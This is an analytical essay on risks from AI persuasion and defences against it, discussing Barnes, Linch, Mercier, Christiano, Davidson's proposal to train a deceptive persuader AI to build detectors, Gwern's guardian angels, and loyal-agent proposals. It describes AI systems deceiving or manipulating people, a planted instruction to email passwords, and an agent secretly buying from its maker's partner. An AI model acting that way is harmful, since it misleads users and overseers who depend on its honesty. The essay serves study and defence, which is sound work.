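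Telling the AI to consult its user does not clearly help. The AI will face choices it can't make alone, and the way it describes them may sway the person it asks. If it avoids every question that might do so, it may be paralysed or settle for options that merely seem safe, but if it is less careful, it may corrupt its user despite trying hard not to.

Shah was more hopeful. People could let AI systems take on new tasks gradually, and could deliberate for a long time before approving anything with a large effect. A well-motivated AI could help them deliberate, and would bring up only arguments it believed to be true or likely true.

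Michael Dickens, who favours a pause in frontier AI development, has since argued that even a friendly superintelligence could give persuasive but mistaken guidance that sets humanity permanently on the wrong path. To improve an AI's moral philosophy, a developer might train it on professional philosophers' judgements of its arguments. The AI would then learn to write arguments that sound right to philosophers, whether or not they are right.

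The effect could be large if most new arguments are wrong. Suppose an AI writes a thousand arguments, of which ten are right, and the philosophers accept eight of those ten but only one in twenty of the rest. They will also have accepted about fifty wrong arguments. Although these judges are good at their job, roughly six out of seven rewards will go to wrong arguments, and further training will make the AI better at writing the kind of wrong argument that philosophers accept.

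Dickens considered whether an AI could prove its moral conclusions, but that would work for only some questions. Dickens also considered penalising the AI whenever judges approve of something provably wrong, so that it becomes good at being correct and bad at persuading people of errors. Dickens thinks this probably wouldn't work either, partly because the AI would be learning on questions with known answers, while the danger is with questions whose answers aren't known.

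A commenter on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* thinks "persuasion" is the wrong name for this problem. The commenter would call it the problem of building trustworthy advisers, to whom people can mostly defer once events move too fast to follow. Either way, people would be relying on advice they could not check.

### Why attack may be easier to train than defence

An attacker can tell when manipulation has worked, because the target signs, pays or changes a vote. A defender has to tell manipulation from useful information, which is often impossible from the text alone. A developer training a persuasive system can therefore score every conversation within minutes, while one training a defensive system may have no agreed answers to train it on.

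Beth Barnes estimates in *Risks from AI persuasion* that $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute conversations with people paid $20 an hour. A political canvasser who held twenty conversations every working day for forty years would have about 200,000, so the money would buy as much practice as 150 such careers.

That is enough for the developer to test 3,000 approaches in 10,000 conversations each. If about one person in five agrees to a request, the measured rate for each approach would usually be within 0.8 percentage points of the true one. The developer could then clearly distinguish an approach that works on 23% of people from one that works on 20%.

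Barnes had doubts about what such training would measure. What people say straight after a conversation may not be what they believe, and a change that lasts long enough to affect their actions is harder to detect. Follow-up surveys would help, as would watching how people use a product over months. Participants earning $20 an hour also have little at stake, so a system that trains on them may mostly learn to persuade people who don't much care. That would prepare it poorly for persuading a minister who is deciding whether to spend billions.

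Persuasion may not need to last, however. Barnes points out that people only need to trust the system more than other sources and come back before the effect wears off. Barnes sets a demanding test for "highly competent persuasion", in which people learn in advance that the AI may lie to them and show them fake videos, then talk to it for as long as they like. The AI passes if about half of them prefer it to other sources for the next few days.

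Barnes estimated a 15% chance that developers could build such a system at least a year before AI capable of long-term strategic planning. The estimate was 30% for each of two weaker systems, a companion with about as much influence as a charismatic partner and an assistant that people allow to filter their news. Barnes called these "very made-up numbers", and they date from the time of GPT-3. One reason they were low is that humans have probably long been under evolutionary pressure to resist manipulation.

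Attackers also need to succeed only once. If each attempt independently had a one in a thousand chance of success, a thousand attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one working. Attempts on the same official are not independent, however. An official who spots one will be warier of the next, which lowers the overall chance, but an attacker who learns from each failure can raise it.

Shah asked why manipulation deserved special attention when people with powerful AI systems could harm one another in many other ways, such as through an arms race. Shah would rather prevent such contests than look for a defence against each one. Part of Wei Dai's answer is that a contest of manipulation favours people with simple, fixed values, because they can block any message that might change their minds. An official still weighing jobs in one region against the safety of the fund has to keep listening,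 and so remains open to manipulation.

Barnes expected whole groups to start blocking messages as persuasion improves, because people who fear manipulation would have more reason to limit themselves and their children to material that fits their ideology. Ideologies that spread aggressively and hold on to their followers would grow. In an extreme case, society would split into isolated groups that could barely cooperate.

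Fixed values protect only against attempts to change values. An official who cares only about the reserve fund still has to find out whether the bank is solvent, and forged accounts will fool that official as easily as anyone else. A simple aim may help the attacker, who can predict which false belief will lead to which decision. The advantage Wei Dai describes should therefore matter most in a long struggle over what people want, and much less when an attacker needs a single loan.

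### Skill without tricks

A more modest argument does not depend on the analogy. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, argues that AI persuasion could become superhuman without "cognitive exploits", meaning inputs that hijack a person's thinking the way a software exploit hijacks a program. Linch describes three rough levels of human skill: the median person, the median professional at their own job, and the best people in a field. By Linch's definition, a superhuman persuader is clearly better than the best people on several important dimensions. Linch's central examples are an AI substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy.

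Linch uses "persuasion" broadly, to include changing what people think others will do. A general who would never start a coup might join one that is bound to succeed. If an AI falsely convinces each general that the rest have already decided to join, each may reason sensibly from what they were told and join too, making the claim true.

Another method on Linch's list comes from game theory and requires no false statement. The persuader decides which true facts anyone collects. Suppose 1,000 banks ask for loans and 300 of them are sound. An official will lend only to a bank that is at least 50% likely to be sound. Each bank's chance is 30%, so the official would turn them all down. The banks then pay for an audit that checks only whether each can meet this month's bills. All 300 sound banks pass, and so do 300 of the 700 unsound ones. A bank that passes is exactly 50% likely to be sound, so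 the official lends to 600 banks, twice the number that are sound. The official may know exactly how the audit works and calculate correctly. A more skilful persuader would be better at finding the test that produces this result.

In laboratory settings, which mostly involve a single text conversation, Linch rates mid-2026 AI systems as more persuasive than professionals but less persuasive than the best humans. In the real world, where persuasion also takes long relationships and organising other people, Linch places them between the median person and the professional. Professional skill could still be enough for an attacker, because high stakes make an attempt worthwhile even at a very low success rate.

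The commenter who prefers to speak of trustworthy advisers asks what catastrophic thing an AI could talk people into that human advisers could not. The commenter also suspects that developers will not let their AI systems speak freely on the biggest questions, such as whether AI systems are conscious, which would limit the damage. The question is a fair challenge to Linch, because leaders have always had brilliant and self-interested advisers, and most of those leaders' states survived. One possible answer is that a gifted diplomat can work on only a few people at a time, while an AI system could give the same attention to every general at once.

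Most of Linch's article predates a November 2026 report on AI acceleration by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. Linch now thinks it somewhat less likely that developers will build or release superhuman persuaders before AI research is fully automated, and leans towards treating a pause in AI development as the higher priority. Barnes had considered a similar order of events. Once an AI can plan strategically better than any human, manipulation is just one of the tools it could use to gain power, and Barnes thought people should then worry mainly about the AI's aims.

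## The view that people are hard to persuade

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist at the French research organisation CNRS, has studied propagandists, preachers, advertisers and others who tried hard to persuade people, and concludes that most of them failed. He thinks people are more often stubborn than gullible, and that they reject true information more than they accept false information. Wei Dai's argument, by contrast, implies that a persuader who searches hard enough will find a way past almost anyone's judgement.

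### How people check what they hear

Mercier's explanation is epistemic vigilance, a set of mental mechanisms that protect people from being misinformed. Some check a message against what the listener already knows, and others check whether the source is competent and means well. If the bank's chair writes that the bank is sound, the official can compare the claim with last year's accounts and bear in mind that the chair wants the money.

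*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010), which Mercier co-wrote, argues that the main danger in communication is dishonesty, since other people are wrong no more often than we are. It compares vigilance to walking through a crowded street. Pedestrians trust one another not to collide, but they also pay some attention to everyone's path, and more when someone behaves oddly.

Experiments by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues in the early 1990s seemed to show that people automatically believe what they are told and examine it only afterwards. Participants read sentences such as "A Monishna is a star", supposedly about words in the Hopi language, and after each one saw a signal showing whether it was true or false. When the experimenters distracted them during the signal, participants tended to remember false sentences as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants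 had no reason to care what a Monishna was. In 2005 other researchers ran a similar experiment with sentences whose falsehood would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", and found no automatic belief. This gives some reason to think that an official with billions at stake would not automatically believe what they are told.

People also seem to be good at allowing for an adviser's motives. *Under the Influence* (2026) summarizes recent research finding that an optimal statistical model best describes how they do this. According to the same summary, though, listeners fail to guard against speakers who exploit the inferences listeners draw from what they say.

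Vigilance doesn't make people closed-minded. Mercier told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that people given a sound argument for the answer to a logic puzzle usually accept it, even if they had felt sure of a wrong answer. He thinks it would be too risky for people to listen to one another so much if they couldn't check what they heard.

### Propaganda, advertising and rumours

Critics of this view usually bring up the Nazis and people who think the earth is flat. Harkness (2020) describes how Mercier went back to the research each time someone raised such a case, and found that Nazi propaganda had not fooled most Germans. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated*, Mercier adds that German propagandists in the Second World War knew the German public no longer believed them, so they tried to discredit the BBC instead. He thinks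 discrediting other sources works only where trust is already low.

According to Mercier, advertisers also mostly fail to change people's minds, and medieval priests despaired of peasants' resistance to Christian teaching. False rumours need a different explanation, because many people do repeat them. Mercier distinguishes intuitive beliefs, which guide what people do, from reflective beliefs, which people may hold with equal confidence but rarely act on. An employee who has seen the boss shredding documents will probably be afraid and keep quiet. People who say that an all-powerful, evil CIA organised the September 11 attacks will often say so in public without fear of the CIA.

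Other false beliefs spread because they match what people already feel. Mercier says that some people in every society oppose vaccination, but that their stated reasons vary. Opponents of early smallpox inoculation feared that it would turn them into cows, while more recent opponents have blamed vaccines for autism or sterility. He concludes that people are suspicious first and then adopt whatever justification is circulating.

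An attacker needs the official to act, so a reflective belief would be of little use. But a trusted person can create an intuitive belief with one sentence, as in Mercier's own example of believing his wife when she says she will be home tonight.

*Book Review*, an assessment of Mercier's *Not Born Yesterday* on the site Traditions of Conflict, agrees that writers have greatly exaggerated human gullibility, but expresses much more doubt that vigilance makes deception rare and unsuccessful. Manipulators can fail to win over a nation and still fool many individuals, as the money people lose to fraud shows. Mercier himself once gave twenty euros to a stranger who claimed to be a doctor with a lost wallet and an emergency to attend to.

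### The evolutionary argument

In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Beth Barnes argues that our ancestors probably gained a good deal from manipulating others and from avoiding manipulation themselves. If a stranger could reliably talk people into acting against their interests in a few minutes, others would have exploited this long ago, and those who could resist would have left more descendants. Easy ways to manipulate people should therefore be rare.

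Barnes adds evidence from recent history. The CIA's MKUltra programme looked for extreme methods of manipulation without much success, though Barnes suspects it was not very well run. People have long been able to fake photographs, and this has not done much harm. Only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017.

But selection would also have produced better manipulators, so this argument alone does not show that the defenders kept up. Mercier rejects the idea of an arms race. He relies on an argument Richard Dawkins and a colleague made in the 1970s and 1980s, that communication lasts only if both sides gain from it on average. If listeners lost by listening, they would evolve to ignore the signals, as cave animals lose their sight. Some gazelles jump on the spot when wild dogs approach, which shows that they are fit enough to escape.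 The dogs can rely on this signal because a sick gazelle can't produce it. Chimpanzees, which have less reason to trust one another, usually ignore a person who points to help them find something.

This argument is about averages, so it allows for rare, serious failures. Suppose 99 honest messages each benefit a listener by 1 unit and one lie harms the listener by 20. Someone who believes all hundred ends up 79 ahead. Evolution would favour catching the lie if that took little effort, but it would not make the person stop listening. If the lie does 200 units of harm, believing everything leaves the person 101 behind. The official may be in the second position, because a single bad loan can cost more than a year of good advice is worth.

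Barnes applies the evolutionary argument only to important changes in behaviour after short contact with an untrusted party. The argument gives much less reason to expect people to resist manipulation by a friend or partner, or by an AI companion they have talked to for months. An AI assistant might earn trust by being right about everyday matters that its user can check, and the user might then rely on it for questions they can't check.

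The argument also assumes that the attacker resembles those our ancestors faced. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) accepts Mercier's conclusion for human speakers, because a person who sounds confident but keeps being wrong loses their reputation. An AI system can produce the same fluent, confident text whether or not it is correct. *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) suggests that such text may not trigger the checks people evolved to apply to human sources. Both arguments are theoretical, and a person who knows that a text came from a machine could trust it less.

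### Election campaigns as a test

Campaigns have money, professional staff and a strong wish to persuade, and researchers can randomly choose which voters a campaign contacts. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 40 earlier American field experiments with nine new ones. In the new experiments, the labour group Working America first recruited voters into a seemingly unrelated opinion survey. Canvassers then visited them and delivered either a message about the candidates or a placebo message. Later surveys compared the voters in each group who had answered the door.

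The earlier studies suggested that contact in the last two months before a general election persuades about one voter in 800, or one in 175 on the most optimistic reading. When Kalla and Broockman added their own studies, the average effect of personal contact, such as a visit or phone call, was 0.58 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval was −0.50 to 1.66, so the data are compatible with no effect.

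Contact with voters did work when it came early and researchers measured its effect immediately. Four studies also surveyed the voters again nearer the election, and three of those studies repeated the same kind of contact then.

| Contact and race | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured later | Late contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislature | +3.0 points | −0.7 | +1.6 |
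| Television, governor | +5.4 | −0.2 | +1.2 |
| Canvassing, Ohio Senate seat | +5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Canvassing, Washington state legislature | +5.8 | +1.9 | Not tested |

Only the effects in the first column of numbers are statistically distinguishable from zero. Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that by election day voters have heard both sides and can rely on the candidates' party labels. When voters can't rely on party labels, campaigns do persuade them. Working America's visits before a 2015 primary in Philadelphia, in which all the candidates were Democrats, raised support for its candidate by about 11 points, measured a week later. Campaigns also persuaded voters on ballot measures, in which people vote directly on a policy.

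Campaigns can sometimes find the people most open to persuasion. In a summary for practitioners, Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that Working America used early experiments to choose whom to visit. In one state this produced 5.6 more votes per hundred conversations than targeting by polls, experience and intuition. Well-chosen information can also persuade people. In the 2008 Oregon Senate race, a group that supported abortion rights wrote to voters who wrongly thought that Senator Gordon Smith shared its position. Campaigns & Elections' *Do Campaigns Still Have the Power of Persuasion?* cites this mailing as an example of successful persuasion.

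Later research has challenged the explanation for the small average effect more than the effect itself. Broockman and Kalla (2023), in *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small?*, tested 291 messages on 113,742 people during the 2020 presidential election. They found that voters respond to new information, especially about candidates they know less well. This suggests campaigns often fail to persuade people because they tell them what they already know. If so, someone who knows little about a subject should be easier to persuade than a typical voter in a presidential race.

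*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* analysed 146 experiments that campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020, covering 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents. The advertisements differed in effectiveness by small but meaningful amounts, so a campaign can gain by testing several and using the best. Nickerson and Rogers (2020), in *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think*, warn that experiments with isolated advertisements probably overstate their effect amid the noise of a real election.

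These results are strong evidence that human campaigns can't easily persuade people en masse, and so far there is no visible mass persuasion by AI either. The results are weaker evidence about whether the official can be persuaded. A voter contacted in August has until November to hear the other side, but an official who must decide by Friday could act before the effect wears off. The loan also has no party label, and the official may know little about the bank. In both respects the decision is more like a primary or a ballot measure, where persuasion worked.

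### Distrusting arguments altogether

People can also protect themselves by refusing to engage with arguments. In a 2017 online discussion, Wei Dai predicted systems that would produce the most convincing arguments for any conclusion and any audience, so that people could not join a discussion without risking having their values hijacked. Paul Christiano thought it plausible that people would come to consider it risky to let a web browser show them unscreened sentences from an untrusted source.

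Hoffman, in *Defense against discourse*, asked whether most people already live in that world. If they mostly meet abstract arguments from people who are trying to recruit them, it makes sense to ignore the argument and ask whether the speaker is a friend. Hoffman's example was an article by the writer Cathy O'Neil that sorted people who make predictions about AI by their social background and interests. The blogger Scott Alexander had complained that O'Neil never argued about whether the predictions were right. Hoffman called O'Neil's approach "almost a fully general defense against discourse" and thought it was reasonable but sad.

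A commenter on Hoffman's post defended judging speakers when people can't judge an argument themselves, since someone with a mistaken theory may know far more than the listener and win every exchange. The commenter ignored one school of economics because Paul Krugman, an economist the commenter trusted, did not take it seriously. Another commenter, Zvi Mowshowitz, thought O'Neil's article was simply a hostile attack on a group its readers already disliked. His objection points to a weakness in judging speakers, because a manipulator can get people to ignore a true argument by discrediting the person who makes it.

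Daniel Kokotajlo expected tools for persuasion to improve gradually and defences to improve with them. He doubted that adversarial examples powerful enough to make people switch sides in a conflict would work on humans. They would be more likely to work on AI systems, because an attacker could steal a copy and test inputs on it without limit. But he thought even a small decline in people's ability to reason together would matter.

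An official who ignores arguments can miss important facts. Suppose 50 strangers write about the bank, 45 of their arguments are wrong, and one of the five correct ones reveals a hidden loss of €200 million. An official who reads none of them avoids 45 chances to be misled but also misses the fact that should decide the matter. This problem looks more serious if, as Mercier thinks, people already reject too much true information. The defence also doesn't protect the official from the friendly colleague, who passes the test of being on the official's side.

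Hoffman suggests that trustworthy people should find ways to prove their trustworthiness through sacrifice, using channels that nobody has yet corrupted. The gazelle's jump is such a signal. A research institute could offer to repay part of the loss if its advice turned out to be wrong, which would be expensive for a dishonest institute. But few honest strangers could afford such an offer, so the official would still miss some good advice.

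### Whether vigilance suits principals

An official who directs powerful AI has some advantages over an ordinary voter in resisting manipulation. The official is paid to be careful, can demand documents, and has staff who can look for errors. People also have more reason to check what they hear when a decision is large.

But a principal often has to act on matters they cannot check. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026), which tests how AI agents respond to pressure from users, explains that anyone can claim to be an expert, so the claim is weak evidence if the speaker may want something the listener does not. It adds that listeners can judge content on its merits only if they can check it. If the official can't tell whether a 300-page valuation of the bank is right, they have to rely on what they know about whoever sent it.

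People who direct powerful AI should often say they don't know. AI advice makes people less willing to do so, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate, according to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026). An official who no longer notices the limits of their knowledge has less reason to ask for a second opinion.

Mercier argues that people faced with a flood of AI-written material will keep relying on trusted intermediaries, such as a good newspaper or a knowledgeable colleague. He grants that if those intermediaries became unreliable, "everything stops working". The official's intermediaries are the staff economist, a few colleagues and the AI system that writes the morning summaries. If an attacker deceives one of them, the official will hear a plausible claim from a source with a good record, and it will pass both of the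 official's checks.

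## The view that an AI assistant can protect its user

The official may be unable to check a 300-page valuation of the bank, but an AI system could read it in a few minutes and compare it with everything the bank has published. Supporters of this view think such help could keep human judgement sound even against an attacker with a very capable AI, because the person under attack would have one too.

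### Matching the attacker

Paul Christiano gave the general argument in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). Suppose unaligned AI systems, whose goals conflict with what people want, control 1% of the world's resources. People control the other 99%, and their AI systems do what they ask. These people can be treated as 99 groups, each with as many resources as the unaligned systems. If every group gains influence as effectively as those systems do, each should end up with about as much influence, so people should keep about 99% of the total. Christiano takes this symmetry argument from Jessica Taylor.

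The argument depends on what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption. This is the assumption that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that wins them a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is "flexible" if people can decide later what to use it for, which matters because they don't yet know what they want in the long run. Despite the name, people don't have to steal or even observe the AI's strategy. If an unaligned AI can find a way to make money, an equally capable AI working for people can search in the same way, and its users keep the money.

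In the ministry's case, the assumption implies that if the bank's chair can pay for an AI that searches for persuasive messages, the ministry can pay for one that searches those messages for flaws.

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, and two of them concern persuasion. If an AI's goal is to do whatever its user wants, an enemy doesn't have to harm the user or the AI, only to change what the user wants. An AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips doesn't have this weakness, because its goal doesn't depend on a human mind, so people can't respond to its manipulation by manipulating it the same way. Christiano thinks people could defend themselves by talking to others only in tightly controlled settings, but doubts that they would accept this, because giving up conversation is harder to bear than hiding from a plague.

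The other failure, which Christiano credits to Wei Dai, can happen even if every contestant is human. A simple ideology such as "maximize the complexity of the universe" may be easier to argue for than a set of subtle values. Its followers could then gain power by persuasion, and people with subtler values could not copy them. Christiano accepts that people often change their minds for good reasons, but he would not assume that converts were right if someone had found the argument that persuaded them by brute-force search.

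Christiano concludes that the assumption "isn't really true" but is close enough to the truth to reason from, as long as people then look at each failure separately. He also notes that a majority doesn't have to match a minority's strategy, because it can stop the minority from using it. Rohin Shah agrees that people who already held 99% of resources, had solved alignment and weren't fighting one another would probably keep their share, but he is less sure how the world would get into that position.

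Wei Dai saw a deeper problem, which was that an AI that respects its user's wishes also respects the user's mistakes, and its rivals can take advantage of them. He compared this to playing chess against a superhuman AI, where the human may know that the opponent is getting better positions but can do nothing about it except hand every move to an AI of their own. Christiano replied that a good assistant would acquire whatever the user would find valuable on reflection and ask later what to do with it. Wei Dai still could not see how the assistant could defer to a person and also plan as well as an AI that defers to nobody, and the exchange ended without agreement.

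A difference in effort could also upset the symmetry. Christiano points out that if the unaligned AI devotes all its resources to gaining influence while people use only a tenth of theirs, the AI could end up with about 10% of the influence instead of 1%. Similarly, the bank's AI may work only on the loan, while the official's assistant also has to manage the diary.

### What the assistant would do

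Suppose the official receives a voice message on Wednesday evening from the governor of the central bank. The governor says depositors will be queuing by morning, so the loan must go out tonight. The failing bank's latest accounts are attached.

A protective assistant would start by verifying who sent the message. It could call the governor's office on a number it already has, or check for a digital signature that only the governor's device can produce. Either check defeats an imitated voice, however good, but doesn't help against the friendly colleague, who really is the person they claim to be.

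The assistant would then check the claims. It could compare the accounts with last year's, with the regulator's records and with other banks' reports of their dealings with this one. A forger would have to make the accounts agree with every document the assistant can reach, whereas a tired official might compare them with only one.

An AI assistant could also point out pressure tactics, such as a deadline that leaves no time to consult anyone. Honest messages can be urgent too, as in a real bank run, so adding a note to a suspicious message is safer than blocking it. If an assistant flags about sixty messages a month and fifty are honest, deleting them all would make the official miss those fifty. If it adds notes that take two minutes each to read, the official would spend about two hours a month reading them.

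A memo that leaves out the bank's losses abroad may contain nothing false, so the assistant would have to look for the evidence that a fair memo would have included. Looking for missing evidence would also help with the banks that choose their own audit, which 300 sound and 300 unsound banks pass. The assistant could propose a second test. If all 300 sound banks pass it but only 100 of the unsound ones do, a bank that passes both is 75% likely to be sound, up from 50% after the audit alone.

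If doubts remain, the assistant could delay the payment until morning to give the staff economist time to look at it. But delay is risky, because a sound bank might fail overnight without the money.

Finally, the assistant could itself deal with the other party, so that the official never sees the message. It could read all fifty letters from strangers, check what it can, and pass on the one hidden loss they reveal without the original wording. This would make Christiano's choice between exposure and isolation less stark, although the attacker would then try to deceive the assistant instead.

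Consumers may get this kind of help first. *Will AI stop us getting ripped off?* (Page, 2026) describes a journalist who subscribed to a newspaper online and found that cancelling required a phone call. He never cancelled the subscription, and the payments stopped only when a thief took his credit card and he had to cancel it. An assistant that made the call would remove the obstacle. Alex Pentland, a computational social scientist at MIT and Stanford, expects personal AI agents to make emotional advertising useless. In a talk covered by Legal Tech Monitor's *The Power of Choice* (2025), he said that an agent shopping for its owner "doesn't see smiling people in ads" and looks only at specifications, prices and other buyers' experiences. Shopping suits an assistant unusually well, though, because the owner can state what they want and soon finds out whether they got it.

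### Finding human weaknesses first

An assistant also needs to recognise tricks that nobody has used before. Tom Davidson, who researches the risks of advanced AI, has proposed looking for them in advance, much as software companies search for security holes in their own products.

In Davidson's scheme, a developer trains one AI to persuade people of both true and false statements. A second AI studies the conversations in which people came to believe something false. It describes the technique that worked, precisely enough for a person with time and some help to check whether a text contains it. A third AI learns to detect that technique and warn people about it. The developer then sets the first AI to work on people who receive these warnings, so it has to find new techniques, and the cycle repeats. The developer gives the public the third AI but not the first, and puts each new generation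 of models through the same process before release.

This would solve part of the problem that attack may be easier to train than defence. The researchers know which statements are false, so they can score the detector, at least on questions with known answers.

The persuader AI has to argue for true claims as well as false ones, because some methods of persuasion, such as giving the listener a figure they can look up, work much better for true claims. Davidson expects the detector to learn that these methods are a sign of honesty, and the persuader to use them whenever its claim is true. When lying, the persuader would have to choose between methods that set off a warning and methods that are less persuasive.

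Some warnings would be statistical. The detector might report that, in similar contexts, deceptive AI systems used a certain technique three times as often as honest ones. If one argument in a hundred comes from a deceptive system, that warning raises the chance of deception to only about 3%. Three independent signs of the same strength would raise it to about 21%. An official who treated every such warning as proof would reject a lot of honest advice.

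Davidson would add evidence from the suspect AI's internal workings and from cross-examination. For instance, a reviewer may suspect that a coding AI wrote a passage of code to leave a security hole, whatever reason it gave. The reviewer can repeat the task with a small change that would stop the passage from creating a hole. If the AI now writes something different, its stated reason was probably false. The ministry could question its own system in this way, but it can judge the bank's AI only from its messages.

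The plan requires someone to build an AI that can deceive people. Davidson himself compares it to gain-of-function research, in which virologists make a virus more dangerous in order to study it. A commenter on the proposal listed criminals, autocrats and advertising executives among the people who should never have the results. The commenter argued that knowledge of the techniques would remain dangerous until everyone had the training or software to resist them, and that it might be best to record how hard they were to find and then destroy them. The AI could also escape or be stolen. Davidson concedes that teaching ordinary AI systems not to manipulate people would not protect anyone from one that a developer had trained to do it.

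If the deceiver mostly rediscovers tricks like false urgency and guilt, leaked results would do little harm, but the detector would add little to what fraud investigators already know. If it finds strong new tricks, the detector would be valuable, but a leak would be disastrous. Davidson thinks the approach might have large benefits or hardly any, and wants experiments to find out which.

### A model of one person

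Davidson's detector would look for the same tricks whoever the target was. The essayist Gwern (2026), in *Guardian Angels*, would build the defence around a single person. Gwern once phoned a great-aunt repeatedly and always reached a full voicemail. The great-aunt had arranged this because she no longer trusted herself to deal with phone scams, and her daughter screened everything for her. Gwern wondered why anyone should expect to do better in a few years, when the callers will be much more capable AI systems.

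Gwern thinks today's chatbots are poor guardians, partly because one personality has to serve everybody. A planted instruction to email someone's passwords to a stranger can succeed because some user might legitimately request that. A guardian angel would serve one person, and its developer would keep training it on that person's emails, chats and corrections. This would change the model itself instead of adding facts to a memory file, and the model would learn to predict what the person would say and want. Gwern speculates that it would then treat a planted instruction as its owner would treat a phishing email, and ignore it.

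The guardian angel would ask its owner whenever it was unsure and train on the answer so that it would not need to ask again. It could estimate its uncertainty by running several differently trained copies and checking where they disagree. Gwern expects many questions at first and later only a few hard ones a day, but a guardian angel that never asked anything would be untrustworthy.

Continual training would at least triple the computing cost, and Gwern advises designers to plan for more than $1,000 a month at mid-2026 prices. A ministry could easily afford that. Gwern suggests that guardian angels of members of Congress could hold an emergency debate at four in the morning while the members sleep, and that those of military officers could supervise weapons too fast for people to follow. Such systems would advise the people who direct powerful AI and sometimes act in their place.

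The guardian angel is still a design. In summer 2026, Gwern was exploring a first prototype, to be trained on roughly a gigabyte of Gwern's own text. Nobody has shown that a guardian angel resists manipulation better than an ordinary assistant.

Gwern calls a guardian angel trustworthy "by definition" because it shares its owner's values. A commenter on the essay replied that people don't have one consistent set of values. Someone addicted to sports betting may want better odds today and want to quit tomorrow. Someone with growing doubts about a marriage may want help staying at one time and help leaving at another. The assistant has to choose which of these wishes to serve, and it would have more influence than most friends do.

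This difficulty is especially serious when someone is trying to change what the owner wants. If a colleague spends a year persuading the official that jobs matter more than the reserve fund, a continually trained model will learn the new priority and defend it as the official's own. A model frozen at the start of the year would detect the change, but it would also resist everything the official had learned from honest argument. Gwern proposes asking the owner, but in this case the attacker has already changed the owner's answer.

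Other commenters doubted the security claim. One expected attackers to replace stern commands with material disguised as information about the owner's personality, or with offers to teach the model how to reflect better on its preferences. Another had tried training models on their own behaviour and found the results very sycophantic. Theft would be worse still, because an attacker could practise on a stolen copy of the official's guardian angel without arousing suspicion, and a more faithful copy would give better practice. Gwern does call for extreme security, with tamper-proof servers and encrypted connections.

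### Making the assistant loyal

An assistant that controls what the official reads has to act in the official's interest. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives an everyday example of one that does not. A user asks an AI agent to find an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, but buys it at $450 because the agent's maker has a deal with that seller. The user may never learn about the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would break a legal duty of loyalty.

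Pentland's answer is a "loyal agent" that a person owns, which keeps its data private and has a legal duty to act in its owner's best interest, like a doctor's duty to a patient. He is developing it with the consumer group Consumer Reports, and in November 2025 he expected the first field trials to begin early in 2026 with volunteers from the group's subscribers. The results he wants to measure include whether users avoid scams. In SuperDataScience's *Why AI Keeps Failing Society*, he recalled that when his team asked residents of Washington DC what they wanted from AI in city government, they asked for a personal AI to defend them against the city's regulations and forms.

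The project also plans a neutral rating service that would test agents' loyalty in simulated settings, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents*. Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* describes the aim as an agent that resists hidden kickbacks and acts in ways its user can understand and expect.

Pentland says this needs no new laws, because the legal duties already exist. But *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026), a report for his own initiative, found that companies selling AI services generally don't agree in their consumer terms to act as fiduciaries, meaning agents bound to put the client's interests first. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) adds that no rule requires developers to disclose their conflicts of interest, and recommends a duty of loyalty for consumer agents, especially in fields such as finance and health. Forkast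 reports that in June 2026 Senator Mark Warner released a draft bill, the AI AGENT Act, with fiduciary-style duties that users could not sign away.

In *AI and Trust*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) doubts that the market will produce loyal assistants. He describes many internet services as "double agents" that seem to work for their users but secretly also work for the companies that own them. He expects AI assistants to do the same, and thinks their friendly conversation will hide it better. He wants laws that limit when an assistant may spy on or manipulate its user, with penalties for the people and companies behind it. He also wants "public" AI models, built by universities, nonprofits or governments and answerable to the public, as a counterweight to corporate ones.

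Schneier argues that outsiders will also attack the assistant, so good intentions at the company would not be enough. He imagines an AI adviser in a trade negotiation. However accurate it is, nobody can rely on it without some assurance that a foreign power hasn't tampered with it.

In *Building Trustworthy AI Agents* (2025), Schneier proposes keeping a person's data in a separate store that the person controls and any AI model can use with permission. The owner could see what data an assistant relied on and who had read it, and could correct errors. He argues that this would make it hard for an AI to manipulate its user. The store would also need protection against attackers who add or change entries. For example, someone impersonating a governor could replace the governor's phone number in an official's records. If the official's assistant rang that number to check a call, it would reach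 the impostor and could wrongly confirm that the call was genuine.

Schneier's store would keep the facts about a user accurate, but it would do less to stop an assistant from selecting true facts to favour its maker. Pentland's legal duty covers that case if someone can detect the selection and a court will enforce the duty, so the official would probably want both protections.

### What else has to be true

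A loyal assistant can be worth having even if it is imperfect. In the earlier example, an attacker spends $100,000 on an attempt with an expected gain of $9.9 million. An assistant that stops nine in ten of the attempts that would have succeeded cuts that gain to $900,000. This is a large improvement for the official, but the attempt is still profitable. To make it unprofitable at the same cost, the assistant would have to stop more than 99% of such attempts.

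To come near that figure, the assistant must be about as capable as the attacker's AI. Gwern estimates that freely available models have usually trailed the best ones by six to twelve months, so attackers everywhere soon get abilities that only the leading companies had. A ministry that replaced its assistant every three years would spend much of that time behind the models available to attackers. Defenders have an advantage in that checking whether a set of accounts is forged can take less skill than forging it well. It is less clear that recognising a subtly misleading argument takes less skill than writing one.

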